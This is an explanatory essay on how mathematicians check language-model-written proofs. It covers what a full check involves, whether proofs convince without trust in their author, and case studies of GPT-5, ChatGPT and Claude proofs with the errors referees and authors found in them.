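# Checking AI-generated proofs in mathematics and theoretical computer science

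## What it means to check a proof yourself

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists settle questions by proof, a written argument that leads from accepted facts to the statement in question. Since 2025, a growing number of these arguments have come from language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large collections of text how to continue the text they receive. A model can write a complete proof in ordinary mathematical English, with lemmas and citations, but its wrong proofs can read just as smoothly. The researcher who asked for the proof has to decide whether to put their name to an argument they did not construct.

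In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, then an optimization theorist at UCLA, used ChatGPT to try to prove that a fast minimization method due to Yurii Nesterov always converges, a question open since 1983, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. ChatGPT "kept giving me incorrect proofs", he said, though the steps before the error were often usable. He kept the correct parts, sent them back to ChatGPT and had a proof within days. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he said. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues used a system built on Gemini, and its proof of a simple case in algebraic geometry was easier to check because they could follow it "line by line".

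Some machine-written proofs now come with a second version that a computer can check. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-open problems in August 2026, it supplied both manuscripts that people had helped prepare and certificates in Lean (Collas, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, 2026). Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Its users write statements and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference.

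### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Ryu and Vakil read prose proofs, written in ordinary mathematical language for human readers, with routine steps left out. A formal proof includes every step, and each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so a machine can check it without interpreting the symbols.

Formal proofs are much longer than the proofs mathematicians usually write. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) relays one theoretician's estimate that a formal proof of a single conjecture of Ramanujan would fill about two thousand pages, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis. Mathematicians therefore rely on readers to fill in steps that any expert could. *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (Jackson, 2009) gives a small example. A paper might say "since 3/10 < 4/13" without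 justification. One reader cross-multiplies and compares 39 with 40, another compares decimals, and a third recalls a lemma about fractions. All three accept the line, but each relies on a different argument that the paper doesn't contain.

Proofs can also omit much larger steps. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem depends on the claim that a formal system can reproduce the proof of his first. Gödel proved the first only informally, and no one published a full proof of the second for decades. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) takes this example from the philosopher Don Fallis. A gap is a step that the written argument does not justify, whether or not anyone can repair it, and the line between a gap and a routine omission depends partly on the audience. Easwaran's test is whether the relevant experts can see the omission and still be convinced. He also requires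 the missing step to be valid, since whole communities have been wrong about what they could skip, arguably including early nineteenth-century analysts.

### Full and partial checks

A researcher has fully checked a proof once they have personally confirmed that the statement is the intended one, that every step follows, and that every cited result supports the step that relies on it. A partial check covers less, such as the statement and the overall structure but not every step.

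A proof can meet two of the conditions and fail the third. Suppose a researcher asks whether every continuous function on the interval 0 < x < 1 has a largest value, and a model answers yes, with this proof:

1. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a bounded interval attains a maximum.
2. The interval 0 < x < 1 is bounded, so the function attains a maximum.

The statement is the one the researcher asked about, and line 2 follows from line 1. But the extreme value theorem applies to bounded intervals that contain their endpoints, and line 1 leaves out the endpoints. The claim is false because f(x) = x gets arbitrarily close to 1 on this interval but never reaches it. Most undergraduates would notice the error, but if the misquoted theorem came from a long paper in a neighbouring field, the reader would have to open that paper and compare the hypotheses.

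A failure of the first condition can be just as hard to notice. Let T(n) be the running time of an algorithm on inputs of size n, and suppose the researcher wants a proof that the algorithm runs in linear time, meaning that one constant C satisfies T(n) ≤ Cn for every n. A proof that starts "given n, let C = T(n)/n" shows only that each n has its own constant. The inference is sound and there are no citations to look up, but the same statement holds for every algorithm that always halts.

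### Four grounds for believing a theorem

The word "personally" in the definition matters because people believe most theorems without having checked them. One's own check is the first of four grounds for belief. Its unusual advantage is that a reader who already accepts the premises, and sees independently that each step follows, does not have to believe anything the presenter says, as Easwaran observes. A proof from an unreliable source, such as a language model, can therefore be worth reading.

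Mathematicians who don't check a proof themselves ordinarily rely on another expert's word. In Easwaran's example, an analyst hears that a side question is equivalent to a large-cardinal axiom, a kind of assumption that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle. The analyst stops working on the question without reading the proof of independence. When a chatbot has just produced a proof, usually no expert has checked it yet.

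A machine certificate is a third ground. It gives strong assurance that the inferences are valid, but Collas writes that kernels check only proofs and that no machine certifies that a statement expresses what its author meant. In Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on AI-written proofs in the online forum of Lean's users, the former engineer Eric Vergo presented a result on Chebyshev polynomials, with more than 3,000 lines of Lean. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, had written nearly everything in roughly 100 hours of running time. The project compiled, so Vergo had a certificate, but he had not made even a partial check himself. He did not think the formal statement was wrong, but he was "genuinely unsure" because some of the mathematics was new to him.

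The producer's track record is the weakest of the four, though people use it constantly. In *The Four Color Theorem*, Lipton (2009) tends to believe that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem correctly, though he admits he has no first-hand knowledge. He knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming, and he likes Haken's modesty about the credit.

Mathematicians who find subtle ideas rarely make basic mistakes, so an impressive argument in a person's proof gives a reader some reason to trust the rest. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich told Quanta Magazine that models don't fit this pattern, because virtually no trained person would make so many elementary errors while also producing subtle, original and correct ideas. A brilliant page in a model's proof is therefore poor evidence that the next page is correct.

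### Whether a proof can convince without its author

Easwaran has a name for what lets a reader do without trust, a term he takes from the computer scientist Michael Rabin. A proof is transferable if it convinces a competent reader by its steps alone, with no reliance on whoever produced it. He explains the idea through an argument that lacks the property. To test whether a large number n is prime, the Miller–Rabin test picks a smaller number at random and runs a quick calculation on it. If n is prime, the calculation never gives evidence against it. If n is composite, at least three quarters of the possible picks expose it. A composite n therefore survives k independent picks with probability at most 1/4^k, and Bayes' rule gives

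odds that n is composite, after k picks ≤ (1/4^k) × odds before.

Twenty picks shrink the odds by a factor of about a trillion, so the person who ran the test has excellent reason to believe that n is prime. Someone who reads the published list of picks has much less reason, because a composite n may have many numbers below it that don't reveal that it is composite, and a careless or dishonest author could have listed only those. The reader has to trust the author's account of how the numbers were picked.

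A model's prose proof is transferable if it includes every step. The mathematician Timothy Chow wrote in the Lean Zulip thread that the origin of a properly vetted argument should not matter, and he is right about transferable proofs. But the same document may also contain claims that a reader cannot confirm by reading. For example, a reader can confirm a reported test of an inequality at a million random points only by running the test again.

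Jackson objects, seemingly with reason, that Easwaran's definition of transfer does not separate ordinary proofs from randomized arguments as intended. If transfer means that every reader reconstructs the author's own argument, then even ordinary proofs, such as a proof that 3/10 < 4/13, fail to transfer. If readers may instead build their own arguments from the author's outline, then "run Miller–Rabin until you are satisfied" also counts as an outline, and randomized arguments transfer too.

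 It leaves alone what he and Jackson agree on, that a competent reader should end up convinced without appeal to authority.

A proof can also be too long for a person to check. Appel and Haken showed in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions differ, but they needed a computer for the case analysis. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that their proof was not surveyable, meaning that no person could go through all of it and see that it was right. Mathematicians trusted a computer for the part they had not read, much as a physicist trusts an instrument, so in his view the theorem rested partly on experiment. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how the dispute over his argument drew on Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

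Swart (1980) replied that mathematical truths are a priori however people arrive at them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Critics can also point to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof by dozens of mathematicians that no one person has been able to follow in full. Easwaran puts its length at around 10,000 pages. Tymoczko's worry concerns steps that nobody can read, so it doesn't apply to a ten-page prose proof, which is surveyable no matter how much computing went into finding it.

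De Millo and colleagues doubted that reading a proof does much on its own to establish whether it is correct. In their account, colleagues at a blackboard, readers of a draft, referees and reviewers each filter a proof, and other mathematicians then spend years paraphrasing, generalizing and using the result. They cited Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. They also described an American and a Japanese group that obtained contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs. Neither group could find the other's mistake, and a third group's proof then supported the Americans.

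De Millo and colleagues concluded from this that formal verification of computer programs was bound to fail because nobody would read or discuss the verifications. The best-known objection is to this conclusion. Leslie Lamport, commenting on his *Letter to the Editor* to the journal that published them, said their observations were excellent but their conclusions were wrong. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, recounts that forty years later a colleague told an anthology editor to leave the paper out because it showed "such polemical overreach"; the editor himself noted that verification is now widespread in hardware design. The paper's account of how mathematicians come to trust theorems holds up fairly well despite the failed prediction. In that account, the process starts with the signing author, before any colleague or referee has seen the argument.

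### What the builder of a proof knows

Someone who has spent months proving a theorem usually has an advantage over every later reader. They know which approaches failed and where, and which examples come closest to breaking the theorem. They also know why each hypothesis is there, because they tried to do without it. Anyone who had tried to prove the false claim about 0 < x < 1 from scratch would have found the counterexample f(x) = x within minutes.

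Terence Tao wrote in the Lean Zulip thread in November 2025 that trying strategies, comparing them with the literature and learning from failed attempts creates value beyond the final text. Some of that value shows in how people write, such as in the order of the argument or a change of notation. He added that a machine-generated proof may be completely correct and still lack this "penumbra of additional insight and understanding". Emily Riehl, whose proposal to require formal verification of machine-generated proofs had started the discussion, concluded that there is more evidence for a human proof than its text contains. As a result, its authors can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even where the written proof has a mistake.

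Someone who signs a model's proof cannot assume either. The text may not even show which steps need the most careful checking. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, notes that models tend to give a deep inequality the same space as an obvious simplification, whereas a human author would usually spend longer on the inequality.

Some of this knowledge is recoverable. Vergo pointed out that a model's failed attempts can remain on file, unlike work on an erased blackboard. Tao agreed. In his own work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, he had found the intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results. Chow doubted that recording every misstep would help readers, and authors learn nothing from a log unless they read it. Ryu, who spent days rejecting wrong arguments, presumably learned a good deal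 about why the problem is hard. A researcher who receives a finished proof in a single reply has to acquire that knowledge afterwards, by removing hypotheses one at a time and looking for counterexamples.

### Being convinced, having checked, and understanding

Conviction is a state of mind, and it can come from any of the four grounds or from none. Easwaran notes that most mathematicians are convinced of the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody has proved it. Checking a proof is something a person does, line by line and citation by citation. It does not guarantee that the proof is correct, since careful readers miss errors. Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. De Millo and colleagues quote Bourbaki, the collective pen name of a group of French mathematicians, as saying that a reader who has only verified each deduction has not understood the proof, and must also see why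 its author chose this chain of deductions over others.

Tao has drawn a similar distinction for research as a whole. Panidapu reports that Tao, at a Stanford symposium in May 2026, divided work on a proof into generating, verifying and digesting it. Digestion includes connecting the argument to the literature, judging which of its tools will work elsewhere, and putting it in a form that a person can teach. AI systems have sped up generation and verification far more than digestion, which Tao called "subjective and human-paced".

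A full check is a form of verification, which requires less than understanding. Understanding does not replace it, because a person can grasp the idea of a proof and miss that one lemma fails in an edge case. In the Lean Zulip thread, Jason Rute raised the awkward case of an author who rewrites a model's proof in their own words and thinks they understand it. Riehl had answered a milder version of his question by saying that everyone might be happy with a prose proof of a simple lemma if the argument is short and looks easy in retrospect. For anything longer, the author's sense of having understood is weak evidence. A colleague can test it by asking why line 14 follows from line 13 and what goes wrong without the second hypothesis. An author who has made a full check can answer the first question but may not be able to answer the second.

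## How a proof emerges from repeated exchanges with a model

A researcher who wants a proof from a language model usually starts by giving it the problem and one or two relevant papers. The model returns a candidate proof. The researcher objects to a step that looks wrong, and the model returns a revised proof, which may contain new errors. The exchange ends when the researcher gives up or has no more objections. A proof that looks finished at that point can still be wrong if the researcher missed an error.

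### A dialogue about a limit theorem

Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025), in *Mathematical research with GPT-5*, published screenshots of two such exchanges. They specialize in the Malliavin–Stein method, which bounds how far the distribution of a random quantity is from normal. They started from a recent theorem about sums X = Y + Z, where Y and Z are multiple Wiener–Itô integrals, a standard family of random variables constructed from Gaussian noise. One integral has odd order p and the other has even order q. By the theorem, if such sums have variance 1 and their fourth moments E[X⁴] approach 3, the value for a standard normal variable, then their distributions approach the normal distribution. The theorem did not give a rate of convergence, so they asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for a bound on the distance from the normal distribution that depends only on E[X⁴] − 3.

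1. After three minutes GPT-5 returned a theorem and a four-step proof. The approach was sound.
2. The authors asked for all the details. The second reply included a formula for the covariance of Y² and Z², and the formula was wrong.
3. They asked GPT-5 to check the formula. The reply repeated it, with a derivation that relied on a false identity.
4. They quoted the identity and asked why it should be true. The reply withdrew it, gave a counterexample and derived the correct formula, which has an extra sum of nonnegative terms.
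5. They asked how the main inequality now followed, and then had GPT-5 write the result up as a research paper.

A small example exposes the error in round 2. The derivation never used p and q being different, so the formula should also hold when both are 1 and Y and Z are the same standard normal variable. The covariance of Y² and Z² is then the variance of Y², which is 2, but the formula gives 1.

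The main inequality happened to hold despite the error. It requires the covariance to be at least as large as a certain sum, which was the whole covariance in the wrong formula but is only part of it in the correct one. Before seeing the correct formula, nobody could have known that the inequality would still hold, and Diez and colleagues write that the error could have invalidated the whole proof.

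The general request in round 3 produced a second wrong justification, while the specific question in round 4 produced a repair. A more specific prompt again worked better when the authors asked for a version of the theorem for Poisson noise, which comes from random points. They opened a new session for this request because they worried that a long conversation might make the replies worse. GPT-5's theorem assumed that the covariance of the two squares tends to zero. The authors asked whether a paper they had supplied showed that this covariance is always positive, and the reply began "short answer: no". They then pointed to equation (2.4) of that paper, and GPT-5 derived the positivity from it. The restated theorem no longer needed the assumption.

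In both sessions, the repair came only after the researcher had more or less found the answer. Diez and colleagues describe GPT-5 as an executor. They had thought such a tool might save time in the exploratory phase of a project, but found the opposite, because they had to verify everything and steer each correction.

### What can change between rounds

The model writes each reply as new text instead of editing the last one, so parts that nobody objected to can also change. In the Gaussian session, the bound in the first reply contained the factor (min(p,q)!)². In the second reply the factor was min(p,q)², which for orders 5 and 6 is 25 instead of 14,400, and the model did not mention the change. The change was an improvement, since a smaller factor gives a stronger theorem and the second reply included an argument for it. Still, someone who had carefully checked the first theorem would not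 have checked the one in the second reply. The published version has a third constant, which does not depend on p or q.

The notation also changed, from X = Y + Z in the chat to Z = X + Y in the published theorem. The published proof still uses the old names when it defines the variances of the two parts as E[Y²] and E[Z²] and states that they add up to 1. Under the new names, E[Z²] alone is 1, so that statement is false as written, though any specialist can correct it at sight.

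A statement can also change between the prompt and the first reply. Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, gave GPT-5 five conjectures about submodular maximization, the optimization of functions with diminishing returns. They attached one or two papers to each, kept their own expected answers to themselves and engaged in almost no dialogue. On the three easier problems the proofs were nearly correct, and the replies show most of the ways a statement can move:

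- **A definition.** One prompt defined a weakened form of diminishing returns. The attached paper used a similar name for a different property, and the reply confused the two.
- **A hypothesis.** The same prompt allowed any convex region. The reply added the condition that lowering a coordinate of an allowed point always gives another allowed point. The proof never used it.
- **A quantifier.** Another reply stated an inequality for every nonnegative step v from a point y. It holds only for steps that stay inside the unit cube. The step in the proof does stay inside, but the reply did not check.
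- **The theorem.** In the second problem, an algorithm may exceed its constraint by some factor in return for a value within a fraction ε of the best. If s measures how irregular the constraint is, the authors expected a factor of log₍ₛ₊₁₎(1/ε), rounded up. GPT-5 returned log₍₁₊₁/ₛ₎(1/ε), rounded up. For s = 2 and ε = 0.01, these are 5 and 12.

GPT-5's factor was the correct one. Feldman and Karbasi had expected a factor that shrinks as s grows, even though the problem gets harder, and they concluded that GPT-5's reply had refuted their conjecture. They noticed the difference because they compared the two formulas. An author who checked only that the answer had the familiar form could have missed it and endorsed the wrong theorem.

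A request for a full version of one proof produced a reply that filled in the missing steps but introduced a small error. The error was to conclude that a function is zero at the origin because it is nonnegative. Nonnegativity shows only that the value there is at least zero, though that was enough for the proof. Even a request to put a finished proof into a LaTeX file changed the wording slightly, but not the mathematics.

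One way to keep a model from proving a weaker theorem than the one intended is to state the intended theorem precisely in the prompt. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) includes a prompt that does this. The theorem concerns a learning method that splits n labelled examples into three equal blocks, for each block chooses a classifier from a given class that fits it perfectly, and takes a majority vote of the three. The claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the class is. Earlier work had proved the bound for the average error and nearly proved the high-probability version. The prompt therefore rules out bounds on the average alone, extra logarithmic factors and special cases. It also requires one constant for all distributions, classes and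 targets, because the theorem would be much weaker if the constant could depend on the distribution.

### How often an accepted proof is right

Suppose now that p is the probability that a candidate proof is right, and that a checker accepts every right proof but also accepts wrong ones with miss rate m. Then

probability that an accepted proof is right = p / (p + (1 − p)m).

If 20% of candidate proofs are right (p = 0.2) and the checker misses 10% of the wrong ones (m = 0.1), then 1,000 candidates include 200 right proofs and 800 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 200 right proofs and 80 wrong ones, so only 71% of the 280 accepted proofs are right. To raise that share to 95% with the same candidates, the checker would need a miss rate of about 1.3%.

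The share of correct proofs, p, depends heavily on what the researcher brings to the exchange. Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, report that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were incorrect while they worked on an open problem, though these were intermediate arguments, not complete proofs. In Amazon Science's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, machine learning theorists describe writing a 50-page paper in three weeks by giving a model sketches of proofs they already had in mind. They put the share of correct proofs at "perhaps only three-quarters". With p = 0.75 and the same miss rate of 0.1, an accepted proof is right 97% of the time.

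The formula assumes that a right proof exists. If the theorem is false, every accepted proof is wrong, and persistence makes an acceptance more likely. The chance of accepting at least one wrong proof within k independent rounds is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

If each check has an independent 10% chance of passing a wrong proof (m = 0.1), the chance that at least one wrong proof has passed exceeds one half at the seventh round and reaches 88% at the twentieth. A researcher who keeps trying to prove a false theorem until something passes will therefore probably end up accepting a wrong proof, even though each single check is fairly good.

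The number of rounds before a proof is accepted affects how strongly the acceptance supports the theorem. Suppose a wrong proof is accepted with probability m = 0.1, and each candidate would have a one in five chance of being right if the theorem were true. A round then ends in acceptance with probability 0.28 for a true theorem and 0.1 for a false one, so an acceptance in the first round favours the theorem by 2.8 to 1. Each earlier rejection multiplies that ratio by 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. In this simple model, a first acceptance in the sixth round or later is more likely if the theorem is false. Real researchers learn from failed attempts, so the exact round at which this happens matters little, but an author who needed twenty attempts has weaker evidence than one who needed two.

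### Why the rounds are not independent

The calculation treats each candidate proof as an independent draw, but in a dialogue the model produces the next candidate by repairing the last one, and the checker's objections determine what it repairs.

Suppose a candidate proof has two errors, one in a calculation that the checker always repeats and one in a cited theorem that the checker never looks up. The checker objects to the calculation, the model corrects it, and the checker accepts the next version. The miss rate in that second round was 1, even if the average on fresh proofs is 0.1. Over many rounds, the model corrects the errors the checker can detect and the others remain, so the average miss rate on fresh proofs can badly understate the risk at the end of a long exchange.

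Repairs also raise p. Diez and colleagues got a correct formula from the question about the false identity, and another attempt from scratch might not have produced one. Dialogue could make the final proof more or less reliable than the formula involving p implies, depending on which effect is larger, and none of these papers measures that. The person who made the objections seems clearly a poor choice for the last check. A colleague who took no part in the dialogue will probably miss different things.

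### Nesterov's method: one theorem kept, one withdrawn

The work on Nesterov's method, which Ryu did with his colleague Uijeong Jang, includes both a proof that the authors had mastered and one that they had merely accepted. For a convex function f, the continuous-time form of the method is an equation for a moving point X(t):

X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0.

Mathematicians knew that f(X(t)) approaches the minimum value f\*, but when f has many minimizers, they did not know whether X(t) converges to one of them or keeps moving among them.

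The proof uses an energy that others had already studied. For a minimizer z, let

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f\*) + ½‖tX′ + 2(X − z)‖².

This never increases and is never negative, so it converges. Suppose that X keeps returning close to two minimizers a and b. The terms that do not involve a or b cancel in E_a − E_b, leaving tD′ + 2D, where D = ‖X − a‖² − ‖X − b‖². This difference converges because E_a and E_b do, and a short calculation shows that D then converges too. But D is close to −‖a − b‖² whenever X is near a and close to ‖a − b‖² whenever X is near b, so it can have a single limit only if a = b.

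Ryu and several other researchers had tried the problem before without thinking of the subtraction. Earlier work had mostly tried to show that two integrals are finite, which works when a larger number replaces the 3 in the equation. ChatGPT generated candidate arguments, quickly ruled out some unproductive directions and produced the final argument. Jang and Ryu filtered out the errors and decided when to abandon an approach. They then gave ChatGPT the finished proof and asked it to adapt the ideas to the original step-by-step method. They are confident that they could have done this adaptation themselves in one or two days.

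The first version of the paper also claimed partial results for equations with a number r between 1 and 3 in place of the 3. Jang and Ryu later found an error that invalidated the whole argument for this extension, and they withdrew the claim. They blame their own checking, which was less careful because the extension was not the main result and resembled the proof they already trusted. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) says of their work that the author "verified all proof details", which fits the main theorem but not the extension.

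A third argument in the same paper also has a problem. After the announcement, James R. Lee sent Jang and Ryu a single prompt that suggests comparing pairs of possible limit points. On the third trial, GPT-5 Pro returned what they describe as a correct proof, and they print the chat log. GPT-5 Pro makes the right subtraction. But the energy it defines also subtracts the integral of s(f(X(s)) − f\*) from some starting time up to t, and it asserts without argument that the result is bounded below. Because the other terms stay bounded, this is true only if the integral stays finite. That is one of the two estimates that earlier researchers could not obtain, and Jang and Ryu conjecture that it may fail. GPT-5 Pro also uses the other estimate, which it derives from the same assertion.

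This gap in the printed log does not affect the theorem, because the proof in the body of the paper uses the simpler energy and needs neither integral. Someone could easily miss the gap, because by then the authors knew that the theorem was true and that the central idea worked, and most of the log consists of correct calculations.

### Majority-of-Three: shortening a known proof

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's project began with a proof that the first author had already found. In the first stage they used GPT-5.5 Pro only to check intermediate calculations and look for local simplifications. They verified the resulting proof, which was correct but long.

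They then wrote a prompt with the theorem and a short list of hints, removed hints one at a time, and tested whether GPT-5.5 Pro could still recover the main steps in some runs. Three hints mattered most. The first was that the majority is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, so it is enough to bound the overlap of two error sets. The second was to rewrite the moments of that overlap as an average over random test points. The third was to add these test points one at a time and study the chance that each new one falls in the error set, given that the earlier ones did. They ran the reduced prompt repeatedly and read the outputs. One output contained the shorter recursive argument, which they then simplified, checked and wrote up.

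In informal tests on 8 June 2026, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof when given only the statement. So the models contributed a better proof of a result that the authors had already proved. Having the earlier proof also made the selection effect much less dangerous. If the authors had accepted a wrong short proof, the theorem would still have had a correct long one, and a bound that contradicted the long proof would have been easy to notice.

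Removing hints also showed them which ideas in the argument a competent reader can supply and which must be stated.

### Five combinatorics problems

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) reports five solutions and partial progress on two more problems, all posed by Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. Padhi worked on them with Anthropic's Claude between June and August 2026, using one conversation per problem. Claude supplied the mathematical ideas, the proofs and all the code. Padhi, whose background in mathematics was a single university course in multivariable calculus, chose the problems, ran the computations, demanded tests and decided when to stop.

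A typical cycle began with a proposal, followed by an objection or a request for a less demanding test, then a computation and a revision. This cycle often repeated many times. Some conversations looped for hours because each new reduction brought back an earlier obstacle in different notation. Padhi broke these loops by asking what result would show that the proposed route was wrong, and by having Claude keep a list of what they had already ruled out.

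The paper lists several errors. A wrong bound in the code corrupted a sequence beyond about its 104th term. Floating-point division made a solver report that no solution existed. A sign error spoiled two days of output before Padhi and Claude noticed that the discrepancy was exactly twice a known quantity. Two patterns each held for five consecutive values and failed at the next, where one predicted 11 and the computation gave 12. According to Padhi, comparison with an independently known quantity revealed all of these errors, and "none was detected by inspection".

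That is good evidence for the comparisons but worrying for the prose. Someone who finds errors only by computing will miss a misapplied theorem or an unjustified limit if it leaves every number unchanged, so the catalogue would not include such errors even if the proofs contained several.

How much this matters varies from problem to problem. One challenge concerned Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting a rectangular chocolate bar. Each bite removes a square and everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. Zeilberger wanted a bar with at least three winning first moves, and the 10 × 42 bar has exactly three. A separately written program confirmed them. The accompanying theorem, whose proof is easy to reconstruct after hearing it once, says that each winning square lies to the left of any winning square above it. Suppose instead that one winning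 square lay directly below another, or below and to its right. A player could bite the lower square and the opponent could then bite the upper one, which would leave the same position as biting the upper square first. Since both squares are winning first moves, the positions after each player's bite would both be lost for the player to move, but no move leads from one lost position to another.

The solution of two conjectures by Manuel Kauers and Zeilberger adapts a long argument about random walks that must stay inside a cone. Padhi states that it cites three components instead of rewriting their proofs, and reports separate checks of the hypotheses that the borrowed arguments need. This is a partial check, though the paper lists both conjectures as solved.

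### When the author can rederive the argument

The number of exchanges with a model is a poor guide to how well an author can check the resulting proof. In three cases, the useful knowledge came mostly from outside the conversation. After about two months of dialogue, Padhi still relied on tests for most of the mathematics. Feldman and Karbasi had almost no dialogue, but as specialists they could tell that an added hypothesis was unnecessary. Diez and colleagues knew their method well enough to spot one false identity in several pages of formulas.

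The authors who could most clearly rederive their results had worked on them before seeing the model's proof. Ryu had tried the Nesterov problem and knew the standard approach, so he could see what the subtraction achieved. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy already had a complete proof. Without such preparation, even experts relied on plausibility, as Jang and Ryu did for r below 3.

Someone who can refute a proof may still be unable to replace it. Feldman and Karbasi at first found GPT-5's proofs for their last two problems convincing, and discovered deep flaws only after examining them in detail. For the fifth problem, GPT-5 had proposed the algorithm they had in mind. They could refute GPT-5's analysis of it but had no correct analysis to replace it, and they were left without a clear conjecture.

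*Even more on AI and math*, a post by a theoretical computer scientist, describes what it can take to go from accepting a proof to understanding one. The author had posed a problem in 2015 and never solved it. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, suggested to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that it first try to prove the problem NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would give one for a large class of famously difficult problems. After nearly an hour, the model returned a proof more than seven pages long. The author works in the area but could not see the intuition or keep the notation in mind. Both men had the model search the proof for faults and test it on many examples, and it found none. The author suspected that the proof was correct but decided that finding a new one would be easier than understanding this one. The result, which the author can keep in mind, was a two-page proof of a slightly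 stronger theorem. Knowing which answer to aim for helped, but the work still took long enough to put the author behind on everything else.

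## What goes wrong in machine-written proofs, and how often

Feldman and Karbasi, and Jang and Ryu, reported errors they had at first overlooked, but these few cases cannot show how common such errors are. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research questions whose answers they have found but not yet published, offers a larger sample. In June 2026, expert referees graded 39 machine-written proofs for the project without knowing which system had written each one. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give the verdict on each proof and quote the referees' reasons in *First Proof Second Batch*.

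Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each of ten questions. The other three were harnesses, programs that call publicly available models, often many times, before returning an answer. They were ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the Moonshot Harness (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton).

A checker can find some errors by reading the proof alone, but finding others requires opening a cited paper, rereading the original question or searching the literature.

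### False steps and missing steps

A checker finds a false step by repeating the deduction or trying it on an example. The first page of Momus's solution to Problem 4, which was about maps between four-dimensional boxes, contained two false inequalities. One referee tested them by scaling both boxes by a factor of c, which leaves the problem's assumptions unchanged. This multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so neither can hold at every scale.

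Sometimes a checker can reject a proof without locating the false step. Problem 1, from computability theory, was roughly whether a countable structure can have symmetries that are each definable from some finite set of its elements, although no single finite set works for all of them. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński had built such a structure out of the rational numbers under addition. Momus produced a supposed proof that none exists, so anyone who knows the example can tell that the proof contains an error.

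Problem 3 concerned weighted sums of coin flips, which are common in theoretical computer science. Each coin comes up 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and coin i has a weight wᵢ ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1. The question is for which p the weighted sum is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. This is false for p between 1/3 and 1/2. For example, with three equal weights and p = 0.4, the sum reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins come up 1, which has probability 0.352. It may well be true for all p up to 1/3, but Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and for some special values. They suspect that settling the full range is about as hard as a conjecture that mathematicians have only partly resolved in almost forty years.

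ChatGPT 5.5 Pro nevertheless deduced the full range from two lemmas. The referees noted that one of these lemmas is slightly stronger than a form of another open conjecture. The UCLA harness relied on a similar lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. A specialist who knew how hard the full range is would have suspected both proofs before reading them, but most other readers would not.

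A missing step can take longer to assess than a false one, because the checker has to decide whether the missing argument exists. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8, on matroids, was mostly clear and covered the easy material at length, but at the crucial step it gave a vague appeal to standard arguments, which the referees found insufficient. ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem depended on a claim that it described as known. The referees spent a lot of time on that claim and think it is probably true but would take substantial work to prove. For Problem 10, on von Neumann algebras, ProofCouncil's approach was correct, but one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the proof.

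### Theorems applied where they do not hold

Another kind of error is applying a true, correctly cited theorem where its hypotheses don't hold, such as using the extreme value theorem on an interval that is missing its endpoints. To find it, the checker has to list the theorem's hypotheses and confirm each one.

In 2025 Richard Schwartz, who set Problem 2, published a proof that a strip of paper can form a Möbius band without passing through itself only if its length is more than √3 times its width. That theorem assumes that the paper bends but does not stretch. For First Proof he asked for the same constant √3 in a setting where the maps cut the strip into triangles and change the lengths of their sides. Momus relied on the earlier theorem, which does not cover such maps, and its solution had no other argument that the ratio must be at least √3. An author in the same field would probably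 notice the error, since the difference between the two settings is easy to picture.

### Citations that do not support the proof

When a proof misstates the theorem it cites, the checker has to open the source to find the error. Comparing the stated hypotheses with the situation in which the proof applies the theorem will not reveal it, because the stated hypotheses are wrong.

Problem 5 asked whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one invariant distribution, meaning a probability distribution over states that the equation preserves over time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, but at the main step it cited a result that holds for almost every starting state as if it held for every one. "Almost every" allows exceptions with total probability zero. If the equation had more than one invariant distribution, two of them would be concentrated on disjoint sets of states,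 and each set would have probability zero under the other distribution. A result about almost every state under the first distribution could therefore fail at every state in the second one's set, so the proof does not rule out a second distribution. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

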